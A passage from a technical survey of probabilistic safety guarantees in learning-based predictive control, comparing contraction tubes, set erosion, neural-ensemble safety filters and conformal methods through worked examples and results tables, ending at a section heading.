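Simulating the error under one plan does not solve the problem either, because the error can be much larger under another. In *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems*, Köhler and Zeilinger (2024) simulated a chain of three masses with springs, dampers and Coulomb friction, which rises steeply near zero speed and then levels off. At rest, the friction damps any difference in speed between the true and nominal masses. When a strong periodic force keeps the masses moving fast, the friction is almost constant and damps very little. The mean squared error was 50 times larger for the moving chain,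 so a tube based on simulations at rest would have been about seven times too narrow for it.

### Reachable sets from contraction

Köhler and Zeilinger look for a single bound that holds under every plan. They assume that the dynamics are known exactly and that the noise w enters linearly, as in f(x, u) + Gw. The noise must be independent from step to step, with mean zero and a covariance of at most Σ_w. The noise can be unbounded, and its distribution can be unknown and change over time.

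The method requires the dynamics to be contracting, which means that two trajectories with the same inputs move closer together. Let A(x, u) be the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the state. The engineer looks for a positive definite matrix M, called a contraction metric, and a number ρ below one such that

A(x, u)ᵀ M A(x, u) ≼ ρM for all states x and all permitted inputs u

The symbol ≼ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalue. If M defines the squared size of an error as eᵀMe, then without noise every error shrinks by at least the factor ρ per step, wherever the plan goes. The noise adds at most w̄ = trace(Σ_w GᵀMG) on average. Because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the current error, the cross term between the two averages to zero, which leaves

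E[e(k+1)ᵀMe(k+1)] ≤ ρ E[e(k)ᵀMe(k)] + w̄

The error starts at zero, so its mean squared size at step k is at most w̄(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ). By Markov's inequality, the error lies in the following ellipsoid with probability at least p:

eᵀMe ≤ (1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ) · w̄/(1 − p)

Markov's inequality requires only the mean squared size of the error, so it still applies in a nonlinear system, where the mean of the error is generally not zero.

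For a scalar system with slope 0.5 everywhere, ρ is 0.25 and the radius at the 98% level approaches 0.82, the Chebyshev radius from the linear case. If the slope can reach 0.8, ρ is 0.64 and the radius is 1.18. This exceeds the limit |x| ≤ 1, so the filter would have no feasible plan. The highest level that leaves any room within the limit is about 97%.

The condition on M must hold for infinitely many states and inputs, so Köhler and Zeilinger enclose all possible derivative matrices in a polytope and check only its corners. This turns the search for M into a semidefinite program for each trial value of ρ. For the chain of masses, the whole design took about two seconds on a laptop. M can also vary with the state, as long as it does not depend on the directions in which the noise acts directly.

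### Keeping the nominal state

The controller combines these sets with indirect feedback, so the shifted plan remains feasible after any disturbance. The nominal state follows z(k+1) = f(z(k), u(k)), where u(k) is the input the machine actually receives.

The proof no longer needs the error to be independent of the plan. The ellipsoid contains the error with the stated probability for every causal policy, meaning any rule whose inputs depend only on noise that has already occurred, including a learner that reacts to past noise. Köhler and Zeilinger designed a controller with a quadratic cost, but their proofs of recursive feasibility and chance-constraint satisfaction do not use that cost. An engineer could therefore replace it with the distance to the learned input to obtain a safety filter, losing only the bound on the average cost.

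The machine and the nominal model receive the same input, with no correction Ke, so the input limits hold with certainty, whereas in PMPSC they hold only with a stated probability. However, the machine must be contracting without feedback control, which rules out unstable machines such as a quadrotor. Köhler and Zeilinger describe an extension that adds a feedback correction for such machines, but the input limits then become chance constraints, as in PMPSC.

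### Results for the chain of masses

The chain has six state variables and one input. At each step, the masses had to keep a minimum distance from each other and stay within a speed limit with a probability of 95%. In one test, each controller planned 15 steps without replanning. The noise was bounded and had a known distribution, to allow a comparison with methods that need a noise bound or the exact distribution.

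| Controller | Computation time | Highest violation rate at any step | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the noise | 27 ms | 14.1% | 1,639 |
| Contraction-based sets | 34 ms | 0.0% | 1,670 |
| Sets from the noise bound | 30 ms | 0.0% | 1,822 |
| 50 sampled noise sequences | 0.99 s | 6.0% | 1,644 |
| 100 sampled noise sequences | 2.2 s | 2.0% | 1,647 |
| 1,000 sampled noise sequences | 31 s | 0.2% | 1,650 |

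The contraction-based controller took only slightly longer than the one that ignored the noise, and its cost was 2% higher. Planning with 100 samples also met the 95% requirement and had a lower cost, but it took about 65 times as long.

In a second test, the controller replanned at every step, and the noise was now almost always zero but occasionally reached dozens of standard deviations. The methods based on a noise bound found no feasible plan. The contraction-based controller violated its limits with an estimated probability of at most 0.17% at any step, based on 100,000 noise sequences. The allowed probability was 5%, so the sets were far larger than this noise required. Some of this excess is unavoidable if one set must cover every distribution with the same covariance.

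### Shrinking the safe set for a whole run

Markov's inequality gives a very large radius at high probability levels, because each additional nine, for instance from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the radius by √10, or about 3.2. Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, avoid this by assuming more about the noise. Their controller has the same structure, with a nominal state that it never resets, but they derive the tightening differently, and their guarantee covers the whole run instead of each step separately. They call the method set erosion because it removes a layer of thickness r(t) from the edge of the safe set.

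They assume that the noise w is sub-Gaussian with a variance proxy σ², which means that it has mean zero and

E[exp(λ ℓᵀw)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)

for every number λ and every direction ℓ of length one. Extreme values are then at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution with variance σ². The condition admits Gaussian noise and all bounded noise with mean zero. It excludes heavier tails, such as the log-normal noise that Köhler and Zeilinger included in their simulations.

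The dynamics must have a known Lipschitz constant L with respect to the state, so that two states with the same input end up at most L times as far apart after one step. If L is below one, the true state stays within r(t) of the nominal state at all steps up to T with probability at least 1 − δ, where

r(t) = σ [√((1 − L²ᵗ)/(1 − L²)) + √((L^(−2(Δ−1)) − 1)/(L⁻² − 1))] · √(ε₁n + ε₂ log(2T/(δΔ)))

with ε₁ = −log(1 − ε²)/ε² and ε₂ = 2/ε². Here n is the number of state variables. The engineer chooses a number ε between 0 and 1 and a whole number Δ to make the result small. With Δ = 1, the second root in the brackets is zero. The first root describes how noise builds up while the dynamics shrink it, and the last factor depends on the probability level. Since δ appears only inside a logarithm and a root, very high levels cost little extra.

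In the scalar variant with slopes up to 0.8, the margin for 60 steps is 0.77 at the 98% level and 0.95 at 99.99%, both below the limit of 1. Markov's inequality with a union bound over the steps would give margins of about 9 and 129. This comparison somewhat favors set erosion, because the Markov margins also cover noise with much heavier tails.

If L is above one, the margin grows in proportion to Lᵗ, which reaches almost 19 after 60 steps when L = 1.05. An engineer would then add stabilising feedback to the dynamics to bring L below one, as Liu and colleagues do in both of their examples. However, their optimisation then limits only the input that the controller adds to this feedback, so a separate argument has to show that the motors can deliver the total input.

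Liu and colleagues show that choosing the input based on the measured state does not change L, because the true and nominal states receive the same input at each step. The distance between them therefore depends only on how f responds to the state for a fixed input. The contraction condition is also unaffected, since it uses only derivatives with respect to the state.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated unicycle with three state variables over 30 steps, and on a simulated planar quadrotor with six over 2,000 steps, or two seconds. Both had to avoid obstacles with a probability of 99.9%, and all 1,000 runs of each were safe. These results are encouraging but cannot confirm the 99.9% level, because they are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The 99.99% level is supported by the theorem and a feasibility comparison, in which the unicycle could still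 pass through a gap of reasonable width, while Köhler and Zeilinger's tightening required a far wider one.

For the quadrotor, the formula gives a margin of about 0.9 at 99.9%, and moving to 99.99% increases it by only about 5%. The margin is a ball in all six state variables, so it has the same size in metres, radians and metres per second. A 0.9 m clearance from every obstacle is large for a small quadrotor. An ellipsoid, as in the contraction method, could adapt to the different scales.

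### Neural ensembles and the certain region

Both methods assume an exact model. Reinforcement learning methods often use neural network models instead, because networks can learn complicated dynamics from large data sets with little prior knowledge. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a safety filter built around such a model.

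The model is a probabilistic ensemble, in this case five networks trained on the same task. For a given state and input, network i predicts a mean μ_i for the next state and a covariance Σ_i for the noise. This makes it possible to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The predicted covariances describe randomness in the machine, which more data cannot remove. Disagreement between the predicted means suggests that the networks have seen too little data. UPSi combines the E networks as follows:

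- The noise covariance Σ̄ is the inverse of the average of the Σ_i⁻¹.
- The nominal prediction μ̄ is an average of the μ_i that gives more weight to networks that predict less noise.
- The model uncertainty Σ̂ is the average of (μ_i − μ̄)(μ_i − μ̄)ᵀ.

The ratio G = Σ̄(Σ̄ + Σ̂)⁻¹ measures how much of the total uncertainty is noise. UPSi averages the diagonal entries of G and calls a pair of state and input certain if this average is at least a threshold ξ. In the scalar example, suppose all networks predict a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and their means have a standard deviation of 0.05. G is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. With ξ = 0.9, the pair is not certain, and the standard deviation of the means would have to fall to about 0.033 for it to become certain.

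The certainty constraint requires the whole plan to stay in the region where the model's uncertainty is low. Without this constraint, the optimiser tends to exploit errors in the model and can choose a dangerous plan that the model predicts is safe. As the learner collects more data, the low-uncertainty region grows and the filter allows more exploration.

### The ellipsoidal tube

Each UPSi plan starts at the measured state, with a tube of size zero. The tube at step n is an ellipsoid around the nominal state with a shape matrix P_n. To find the next ellipsoid, UPSi linearises the ensemble along the plan. Let F be the resulting matrix for the error, including any feedback correction. The old ellipsoid, moved forward by F, has the shape matrix FP_nFᵀ. The noise lies in an ellipsoid with the shape matrix cΣ̄, where c is the assumed bound on its squared size. The sum of two ellipsoids is not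 generally an ellipsoid, so UPSi encloses it in a larger one:

Q = (1 + 1/β)FP_nFᵀ + (1 + β)cΣ̄

This encloses the sum for any positive β, and a simple formula gives the β that minimises the trace. A second enlargement of the same kind adds the largest possible linearisation error, which depends on how quickly the slopes of the dynamics and the size of the noise can change.

For one state variable, the formula adds the two radii. With F = 0.5, noise of standard deviation 0.1 truncated at the 99% level and no linearisation error, the radius approaches 0.52. The tube is robust, meaning its guarantee covers every noise sequence within the bound. UPSi's theory therefore does not apply to Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, and truncating that noise reintroduces a false bound.

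The theory also assumes that, inside the certain region, the ensemble predicts the mean without bias and no network underestimates the noise. Agreement between networks does not prove either claim, since networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. A threshold of ξ = 0.7, which UPSi used in one benchmark, also allows the means of a scalar prediction to spread by up to 65% of the noise standard deviation, and the tube does not account for this disagreement. PMPSC uses a credible set to widen its tube so that it covers model uncertainty with a stated probability, but only for linear models.

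The printed certainty constraint needs correcting. To keep the whole tube certain, it requires certainty of at least a threshold ξ within a distance ℓR of the plan, where R is the radius of the tube in the space of states and inputs and ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the certainty measure. If ℓ is below one, this leaves part of the tube unchecked. With ℓ = 0.1 and R = 1, for example, certainty at the edge of the tube could fall 0.09 below ξ. The inequality in the paper's proof instead supports requiring certainty of at least ξ + ℓR on the plan itself.

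Frauenknecht and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the optimisation stays feasible. One assumption, which they do not derive from the model, is that a tube recomputed from the new measurement is never larger than the remaining part of the old tube.

### What the UPSi experiments tested

All 100,000 simulated trajectories of a cart-pole system stayed inside the full tube of predicted ellipsoids. The model had abundant data, and the noise bound and Lipschitz constants were known.

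The learning experiments used a simpler filter. It has no feedback correction, ignores the linearisation error, and checks certainty only on the nominal plan. It adds variances from step to step instead of radii, much as a PRS does, which would reduce the radius of 0.52 to 0.30. The constraints are soft. If the solver fails, the filter follows its last plan, and once that plan runs out, the learner's action is applied unfiltered. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

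The UPSi experiments used three simulated machines: a pendulum with two state variables, a cart with four and a drone with twelve. The main comparison was with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble filter by Gronauer and colleagues that has no certainty constraint. Over eight random seeds, UPSi accumulated fewer constraint violations than XMPSC during training, with the clearest improvement on the cart and the drone. The learners reached similar returns. The comparison excluded another ensemble filter, by Güzelkaya and colleagues, because it resembles XMPSC and has no published code.

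Frauenknecht and colleagues show the violations as curves and tabulate a different kind of failure, the number of training steps at which the solver found no plan:

| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps without a plan, UPSi | 11 (0.04%) | 382 (0.75%) | 430 (0.42%) |
| Steps without a plan, XMPSC | 142 (0.56%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 664 (0.65%) |
| Share of actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
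| Share of actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Computation time per step, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi found a plan more often even though it intervened more. On the drone, it changed at least 81% of the actions, although many of these changes may have been small. It also takes at least 10 seconds per step, which is far too slow to fly a real drone.

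For the drone, the ellipsoid that bounds the noise contains a Gaussian error with a probability of only 40%. However, the limits apply only to roll and pitch, and the ellipsoid extends 3.2 standard deviations along any single variable, which corresponds to 99.9%. For the pendulum, it extends only 1.6 standard deviations, or 88%. Frauenknecht and colleagues chose these settings by grid search, which is practical in simulation but would require many unsafe trials on a physical machine.

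### Learning the barrier as well

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address a harder problem, in which the agent knows neither the dynamics nor the safe set. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. Their method, PECTS, learns a neural ensemble and a control barrier function h from these data. Its planner maximises the expected reward itself rather than filtering another learner's actions. It discards sampled plans that at any step violate the averaged barrier condition, E[h(next state)] ≥ κ h(current state), with κ between 0 and 1. At each step of a simulated plan, PECTS picks one network of the ensemble at random, and the condition must hold for that network. Model uncertainty therefore affects which plans are discarded, but PECTS has no constraint that keeps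 plans out of regions where the networks disagree.

Its safety theorem extends the bound of Cosner and colleagues on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. That bound requires a limit δ on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step. The output of the barrier network lies between −1 and 1, so δ = 2 always works but is usually far too cautious. Kaypak and colleagues choose a smaller δ and add the probability of exceeding it. For Gaussian noise, the bound becomes

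T(κᴷh(s₀)/δ, σ√S/δ) + K exp(−δ²/(2σ²))

where T(a, b) = (b²/(a + b²))^(a+b²) eᵃ and S = (1 − κ²ᴷ)/(1 − κ²) for κ below one. The state s₀ is the starting point, and σ² bounds the variance of h after one step. With κ = 0.99, σ = 0.02, 60 steps and a start where h is close to 1, the older bound on the probability of leaving is 45%. With δ = 0.12, the new one is 0.6%.

To apply this figure to a real machine, an engineer has to know that the condition on h holds for the true dynamics at every step and that the learned safe set contains no unsafe states. PECTS enforces the condition only for its learned model. Kaypak and colleagues report that PECTS outperformed the baseline methods in simulation, but this does not verify either requirement.

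### Comparing the methods

No method in this section combines unbounded noise, a learned nonlinear model and a stated probability that the model is accurate enough. The contraction and set-erosion methods treat the noise rigorously but assume an exact model, while UPSi and PECTS learn the model but assume that it is accurate where they use it. Köhler and Zeilinger leave uncertain model parameters to future work, but they mention related contraction methods for bounded model error, so a nonlinear design with two tubes, like PMPSC's, seems possible.

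| Method | Noise allowed | Model | Guarantee | Assumed rather than checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMPSC | Gaussian | Linear, learned | State and input limits at each step, with a stated probability | True dynamics are linear; noise level; error bound far from the data |
| Contraction (Köhler and Zeilinger) | Independent, mean zero, bounded covariance | Nonlinear, known | State limits at each step with a stated probability; input limits with certainty | Model is exact; covariance bound |
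| Set erosion (Liu and colleagues) | Sub-Gaussian | Nonlinear, known | State limits over a whole run of fixed length, with a stated probability | Model is exact; Lipschitz constant; variance proxy |
| UPSi, theory (Frauenknecht and colleagues) | Bounded | Neural ensemble | All limits, for every noise sequence within the bound | No bias and no underestimated noise in the certain region; noise bound; Lipschitz constants; tubes that do not grow on replanning |
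| UPSi, tested version | No formal condition | Neural ensemble | None | Simplified tube is wide enough |
| PECTS (Kaypak and colleagues) | Known bounds on variance and tails | Neural ensemble and neural barrier | Bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps | Learned barrier is correct; its condition holds for the true dynamics at every step |

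## Assumptions that can fail and what happens then

Every method compared above depends on the engineer's assumptions. For PMPSC, the scalar example is simple enough that we can calculate how far the stated probability falls when an assumption is false.

### The size and shape of the noise

PMPSC assumes Gaussian noise with mean zero and a known standard deviation. With an exact model, the PRS of radius 0.27 then contains the error with probability 98%. If the true standard deviation is 0.15 instead of 0.10, this probability drops to 88%, and the violation rate can reach 12% instead of 2%. Higher probability levels are more sensitive to this mismatch. With the radius of 0.41, which covers a whole run of 60 steps, the error is outside the tube at an average of 0.02 steps per run under the assumed noise and about one step per run under the larger noise.

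Sampling error rarely explains a mistake this large. The car recording contains 300 measurements, enough to estimate the standard deviation of Gaussian noise to within about 8%. If the estimate is off by a factor of 1.5, conditions more likely changed after the recording, for instance because the wind picked up.

If the noise was already larger than assumed during the recording, the credible set is also too small. With noise 1.5 times the assumed level, the 99% credible set contains the true values in only 87% of cases for the scalar example's two coefficients, and in about 5% for the car's 48. For the car, the polytope around the credible set happens to compensate for this, because its error bound is at least 2.4 times the exact one, which more than covers the factor of 1.5. An engineer who switched to the exact bound would lose this protection.

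Noise with a non-zero mean has a similar effect. If the mean is 0.05, the error settles around 0.10, and the PRS contains it with probability 93%. *Robustifying Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems with Chance Constraints* allows a non-zero mean by moving the centre of the set, but the engineer has to know the mean.

Sets based on Chebyshev's inequality require no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but they still require a bound on the covariance. In the scalar example, the set has a radius of 0.82, which takes up most of the permitted range. The guarantee degrades slowly if the true covariance exceeds the bound. When the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the assumed value, the set still contains the error with probability at least 95.5% under any distribution. If the noise is also Gaussian, the error leaves the set about twice in a million steps.

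### Calibrating on past errors

Conformal prediction doesn't require a covariance or a distribution. The engineer collects N past errors, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the one at position (N + 1)p, rounded up, as the radius. Suppose the next error is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that the joint distribution of all N + 1 errors is the same in any order. Its rank among all N + 1 is then equally likely to be any position, so the interval contains it with probability at least p.

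For p = 98%, 49 errors are enough, and the radius is the largest of them. However, the 98% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 49 errors, the resulting interval has a 37% chance of covering less than 98% of future errors. The scenario approach's 342 samples reduced this chance to 0.1%.

Successive errors in one run are not exchangeable, because each error carries over into the next. In *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025) therefore build regions for whole error trajectories and combine them with indirect feedback. In the scalar example, an engineer could record the largest error in each of 49 runs of 60 steps. With the largest of these values as its radius, the region contains the error throughout a new run with probability 98%. The noise may be correlated within a run, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

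In a linear system, the error follows the same equation under every plan, so old runs stay representative for calibration when the learner changes. With model error or nonlinear dynamics, the error depends on where the learner takes the machine, so each policy improvement changes the data that the calibration relies on.

One response is to adjust the interval during operation. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, use adaptive conformal prediction inside an MPC controller. The method replaces the fixed failure probability α with a value that changes at every step:

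α(k+1) = α(k) + η(α − m(k))

Here m(k) is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. A miss lowers α(k), which widens the interval, and every hit narrows it slightly. In the long run, the share of misses approaches α even if the data change.

This guarantee applies to the long-run average and does not bound the probability of a miss at any particular step. With α = 0.02 and η = 0.005, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of 2% only after about 20,000 steps, or 33 minutes. A larger η shortens this time, but a single miss can then make α(k) negative. With η = 0.05, a miss takes α(k) from 0.02 to −0.029, and it stays negative for about 30 steps. During those steps, the theory requires an interval that contains every possible value. This tightens the constraint by an infinite amount, so no plan can satisfy it.

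Zhou and colleagues also fit separate upper and lower limits that vary with the state, to avoid using one wide interval everywhere. As printed, their method fits these limits to the absolute value of the prediction error, which discards its sign. Both limits then lie above the prediction, but the dangerous errors lie below it, so the calibration step has to widen the interval to cover them.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that adaptive conformal prediction generally fails to provide probabilistic guarantees for control. Its own method updates the policy in stages. At each stage, it bounds how much the new policy can change the data distribution and enlarges the calibrated set to account for that change, so the guarantee depends on the bound. Another approach gives more weight to past data that resemble what the new policy will produce.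 *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that these weights are hard to compute, particularly in high-dimensional spaces, and that this has limited the approach's practical use. For a linear machine with a well-known model, whole-run calibration avoids all these difficulties.

### Noise that is correlated in time

Wind gusts, slopes and temperature changes usually last longer than one step, so successive disturbances tend to push in the same direction. The table shows the effect in the scalar example when the correlation between disturbances falls geometrically with the time between them and the standard deviation of the noise stays at 0.1.

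| Correlation between successive disturbances | Probability that the radius of 0.27 contains the error | Radius needed for 98% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 99.7% | 0.21 |
| 0 | 98% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 85% | 0.44 |
| 1 (constant disturbance) | 82% | 0.47 |

Weak feedback makes this worse because more of the earlier error carries over to each step. If the feedback left 90% of the error at each step instead of 50%, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce a 98% level to 85%.

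Fiacchini and Alamo solve the problem with a correlation bound. This is a matrix Γ_w, larger than the noise covariance, for which

E[e(k+1)e(k+1)ᵀ] ≼ A_K E[e(k)e(k)ᵀ] A_Kᵀ + Γ_w

holds at every step. The engineer then computes the sets as before, with Γ_w in place of Σ_w. To find Γ_w, the engineer needs an upper bound on the noise covariance and on how slowly the correlation decays. For a single state variable whose squared correlation falls by a factor γ per step, their formula becomes

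Γ_w = Σ_w [γη/(q − γη) + 1/(1 − q)], with η = A_K²

where the engineer chooses q between η and 1 to make the result small. With a correlation of 0.5, γ and η are both 0.25, and the bracket approaches 5/3 as q approaches 0.25. The resulting radius is 0.35, exactly what the table requires. With several state variables the bound is usually looser. Fiacchini and Alamo also tested a disturbance that is random but constant over time. All their simulations used violation probabilities between 10% and 50%, far above those of a typical safety certificate.

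Chaouach, Fiacchini and Alamo (2022), in *Stochastic model predictive control for linear systems affected by correlated disturbances*, use these sets in an MPC controller with indirect feedback. They prove that the controller remains feasible and satisfies its chance constraints without assuming stationary noise. Neither proof uses the cost function, so a safety filter could use the same constraints. The printed optimisation propagates the correlation bound along the horizon with A, but it should use A + BK. In the scalar example, where A = 1, this error would make the tube grow at every planned step instead of levelling off.

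These sets do not correct errors in the learned model. Bayesian regression also assumes independent noise, and correlated noise biases its estimate in a way that more data cannot correct. Suppose the noise in the recording has a correlation of 0.5. The state then contains past disturbances that resemble the current one, so the regression attributes part of the noise to the state. With the 660 measurements of the scalar example, the estimate of a is about 0.04 too high, while the 99% credible set extends only 0.024.

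### A model of the wrong form

As with the simulated car, the credible set is valid only if some linear model is exactly right. If none is, collecting more data can make the machine less safe.

Suppose the recording in the scalar example covers only states between −1 and 0.5. Beyond 0.5, an extra outward push of 0.1 per step acts on the machine, as it might on a car where the road slopes towards its edge. The regression cannot detect the push. If the learner holds the nominal state at its upper limit, the error settles around 0.2 instead of zero. The table gives the resulting violation rates for a certificate that permits 2%.

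| Measurements | Limit on the nominal state | Actual violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 660 | 0.60 | 4% |
| 2,640 | 0.65 | 10% |
| Unlimited | 0.70 | 20% |

With few measurements, the wide credible set happens to cover the missing effect. More measurements from the same region shrink the set until it no longer covers that effect.

The simplest remedy is to add an allowance to the model-error bound for effects the model omits. After 660 measurements, an allowance of 0.1 widens the tube from 0.40 to 0.60 and keeps the nominal state within 0.40. The certificate is valid again if the allowance is large enough, which the engineer has to judge from physical knowledge. A Gaussian process reduces the need for such an allowance but depends on a suitable kernel.

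A poor prior matters mainly when data are scarce, but a narrow prior can distort the estimate even with the 660 measurements of the scalar example. With a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03, the estimate of a would fall from 1 to 0.94, and 1 would lie well outside the resulting credible set. A wide prior is therefore safer, but it enlarges the tube in directions that the data do not cover.

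### Very small probabilities

In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argue that learned bounds become unreliable at the low failure probabilities that dangerous machines require. They consider a car that must avoid human drivers. If each ten-second plan fails with probability 0.001, the car violates its safety condition about every three hours. They estimate that the failure probability for human drivers is below 10⁻⁷, and set a target of 10⁻⁸ for automated ones. The published methods they surveyed used failure probabilities of 0.001 or higher.

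Common trajectory models were tested on drone recordings of German highway traffic under favourable conditions. The models knew each car's target lane, every test situation had close matches in the training data, and predictions covered only two seconds. A Gaussian model predicted the frequency of unusual trajectories accurately for probabilities down to about 0.01, but poorly for smaller ones. Mixtures of up to four Gaussians did no better. A tube of five standard deviations, which would correspond to a probability of roughly 10⁻⁷, already reached into the neighbouring lanes.

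Quantile regression, which estimates the limits directly without assuming a distribution, also failed at low probabilities because hardly any data lie outside the limits. The smallest probability it could estimate accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If this trend continues, reaching 10⁻⁸ would require data from trillions of kilometres of driving, comparable to the 5 trillion kilometres that all vehicles in the United States drove in 2018. Cheng and colleagues support the trend with a result from learning theory, which shows that the data needed for a failure probability δ grow at least in proportion to 1/δ.

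The argument is strong for human behaviour, but it applies less directly to a machine's own noise. In one synthetic test with Gaussian data, a model fitted to 10,000 points predicted rare events very well. With non-Gaussian noise added, violations at low probabilities were about ten times as frequent as predicted in one case and far rarer than predicted in another. Extrapolation therefore works if the engineer knows the family of the distribution, for instance from the physics of a sensor. The more recent simulations in earlier sections do not settle the question, because they tested no failure probabilities below 0.1%.

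Cheng and colleagues suggest replacing part of the statistics with rules that other drivers can be expected to obey, such as not pretending to yield and then accelerating. The safety argument then assumes that drivers follow these rules, in place of an assumption about the tails of a distribution. They also note that a system with redundant components can reach 10⁻⁸ even if no single component does, but only if the components fail independently.

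### Inputs that saturate

A motor cannot exceed its maximum power, so it cannot deliver the full correction Ke just after a large disturbance, when the largest correction is needed. In the scalar example with |u| ≤ 0.3 and no nominal input, the saturated input reduces an error of 1 only to 0.7, rather than to the 0.5 predicted by the linear equation.

How much this matters depends on what the machine does without control. If it returns to rest by itself, saturation only delays recovery. An unstable machine may never recover. Take

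x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with |u| ≤ 0.3

At x = 1.5, the state grows by 0.3 per step, which is the most the input can cancel. Beyond 1.5, the distance from that point grows by 20% per step even at full input, unless noise pushes the state back. With probability one, Gaussian noise eventually carries the state so far past 1.5 that it never returns, and the machine then violates its limits at every later step. Therefore, no controller can guarantee a fixed probability of staying within the limits at each step indefinitely, although failure may be extremely unlikely within the machine's lifetime.

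The controller in *On Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Bounded Control Inputs* (2009) keeps the input within its limits by construction. It calculates each past disturbance from the measured states and caps its size before feeding it back. If the cap is 0.2 and the feedback gain is −0.5, this part of the input never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. The variance of the state stays bounded if the system is asymptotically stable without control. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) combines this capped feedback with chance constraints on the state. Both methods optimise the feedback online, so the computation grows with the horizon.

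*A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini, 2026) keeps the simple structure of a tube and includes saturation in the error equation. If the nominal input v respects the limit, each component of the correction that the machine receives lies between zero and the intended correction. With one input, the error therefore moves to a point between Ae, where saturation blocks all of the correction, and (A + BK)e, where it blocks none. If the same quadratic measure of the error shrinks by a factor λ in both cases, the earlier argument with Markov's inequality gives a PRS. The error must shrink even without any correction, so A has to be stable.

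The scalar example has A = 1 and just misses this condition. With A = 0.9, K = −0.4, an input limit of 0.3 and a nominal input within 0.1, λ is 0.81. The radius at the 98% level is then 1.62, so no plan is feasible. The contraction method of Köhler and Zeilinger gives the same radius because it uses no feedback correction.

Karam and colleagues reduce the radius by accounting for how rarely the input saturates. Their refined formula gives 0.83, almost the same as without an input limit. However, the proof wrongly assumes that the mean squared error, given that the error is large enough to saturate the input, is no greater than the overall mean. The refined bound can therefore fail when disturbances are rare but enormous. Noise that is zero except for a jump of ±100 once in a million steps has the required variance of 0.01. With v = 0, it produces a mean squared error of about 0.050, well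 above the refined bound of 0.014. For Gaussian noise, the refined bound holds in this example because errors large enough to saturate the input are so rare. The cautious radius of 1.62 is valid for both kinds of noise.

### A state that is measured imperfectly

PMPSC uses the exact state x(k), but sensors are noisy and often measure only part of it. Muntwiler, Wabersich and colleagues (2022), in *LQG for Constrained Linear Systems*, combine indirect feedback with a Kalman filter. This standard algorithm predicts the state from the model and then corrects the prediction in proportion to the difference between the expected and the actual measurement. The machine receives v + K(x̂ − z), where x̂ is the estimate. With Δ = x − x̂, the error becomes

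e(k+1) = (A + BK)e(k) − BKΔ(k) + w(k)

The estimation error Δ follows its own linear equation, which does not depend on the plan, so the engineer can compute the joint covariance of e and Δ in advance and tighten the constraints as before. The nominal state still continues from its own prediction, so the proof of recursive feasibility carries over.

In the scalar example, suppose the sensor has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the noise. The standard deviation of the error then rises from 0.115 to 0.140. The old radius of 0.27 contains the error with probability 94.5%, and restoring 98% requires a radius of 0.33.

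Muntwiler and colleagues simulated a chain of four integrators in which only the first state variable is measured and the second had to stay within a limit with probability 84%. They compared their controller with linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which is optimal when there are no constraints, and with two controllers that start each new plan from the estimated state whenever possible. They tested two starting conditions, one near zero on average and one away from it, and each result comes from 100,000 runs.

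| Controller | Cost, first start | Highest violation rate | Cost, second start | Highest violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQG, no constraints | 378 | 16.1% | 439 | 35.3% |
| Indirect feedback | 378 | 16.1% | 482 | 16.1% |
| Direct feedback | 554,982 | 0.3% | 695,383 | 2.5% |
| MPC that ignores noise | 146,664 | 5.5% | 344,724 | 9.6% |

The rate of 16.1% is consistent with the permitted 16% because it is the maximum over many time steps. So the new controller used all of the permitted risk, and it matched the unconstrained optimum where that was safe enough. The very high cost of direct feedback is partly due to the test, whose limit lies only one standard deviation from the centre.

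The guarantee requires an exact model and Gaussian noise with known covariances. Adding a learned model is not straightforward, because the Kalman filter would use the same wrong coefficients as the plan. Sensor noise also biases the regression. With the sensor above, fitting the scalar model to measured instead of true states underestimates a by 0.04. As before, this error is larger than the credible set allows, and more data does not correct it.

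### The first plan

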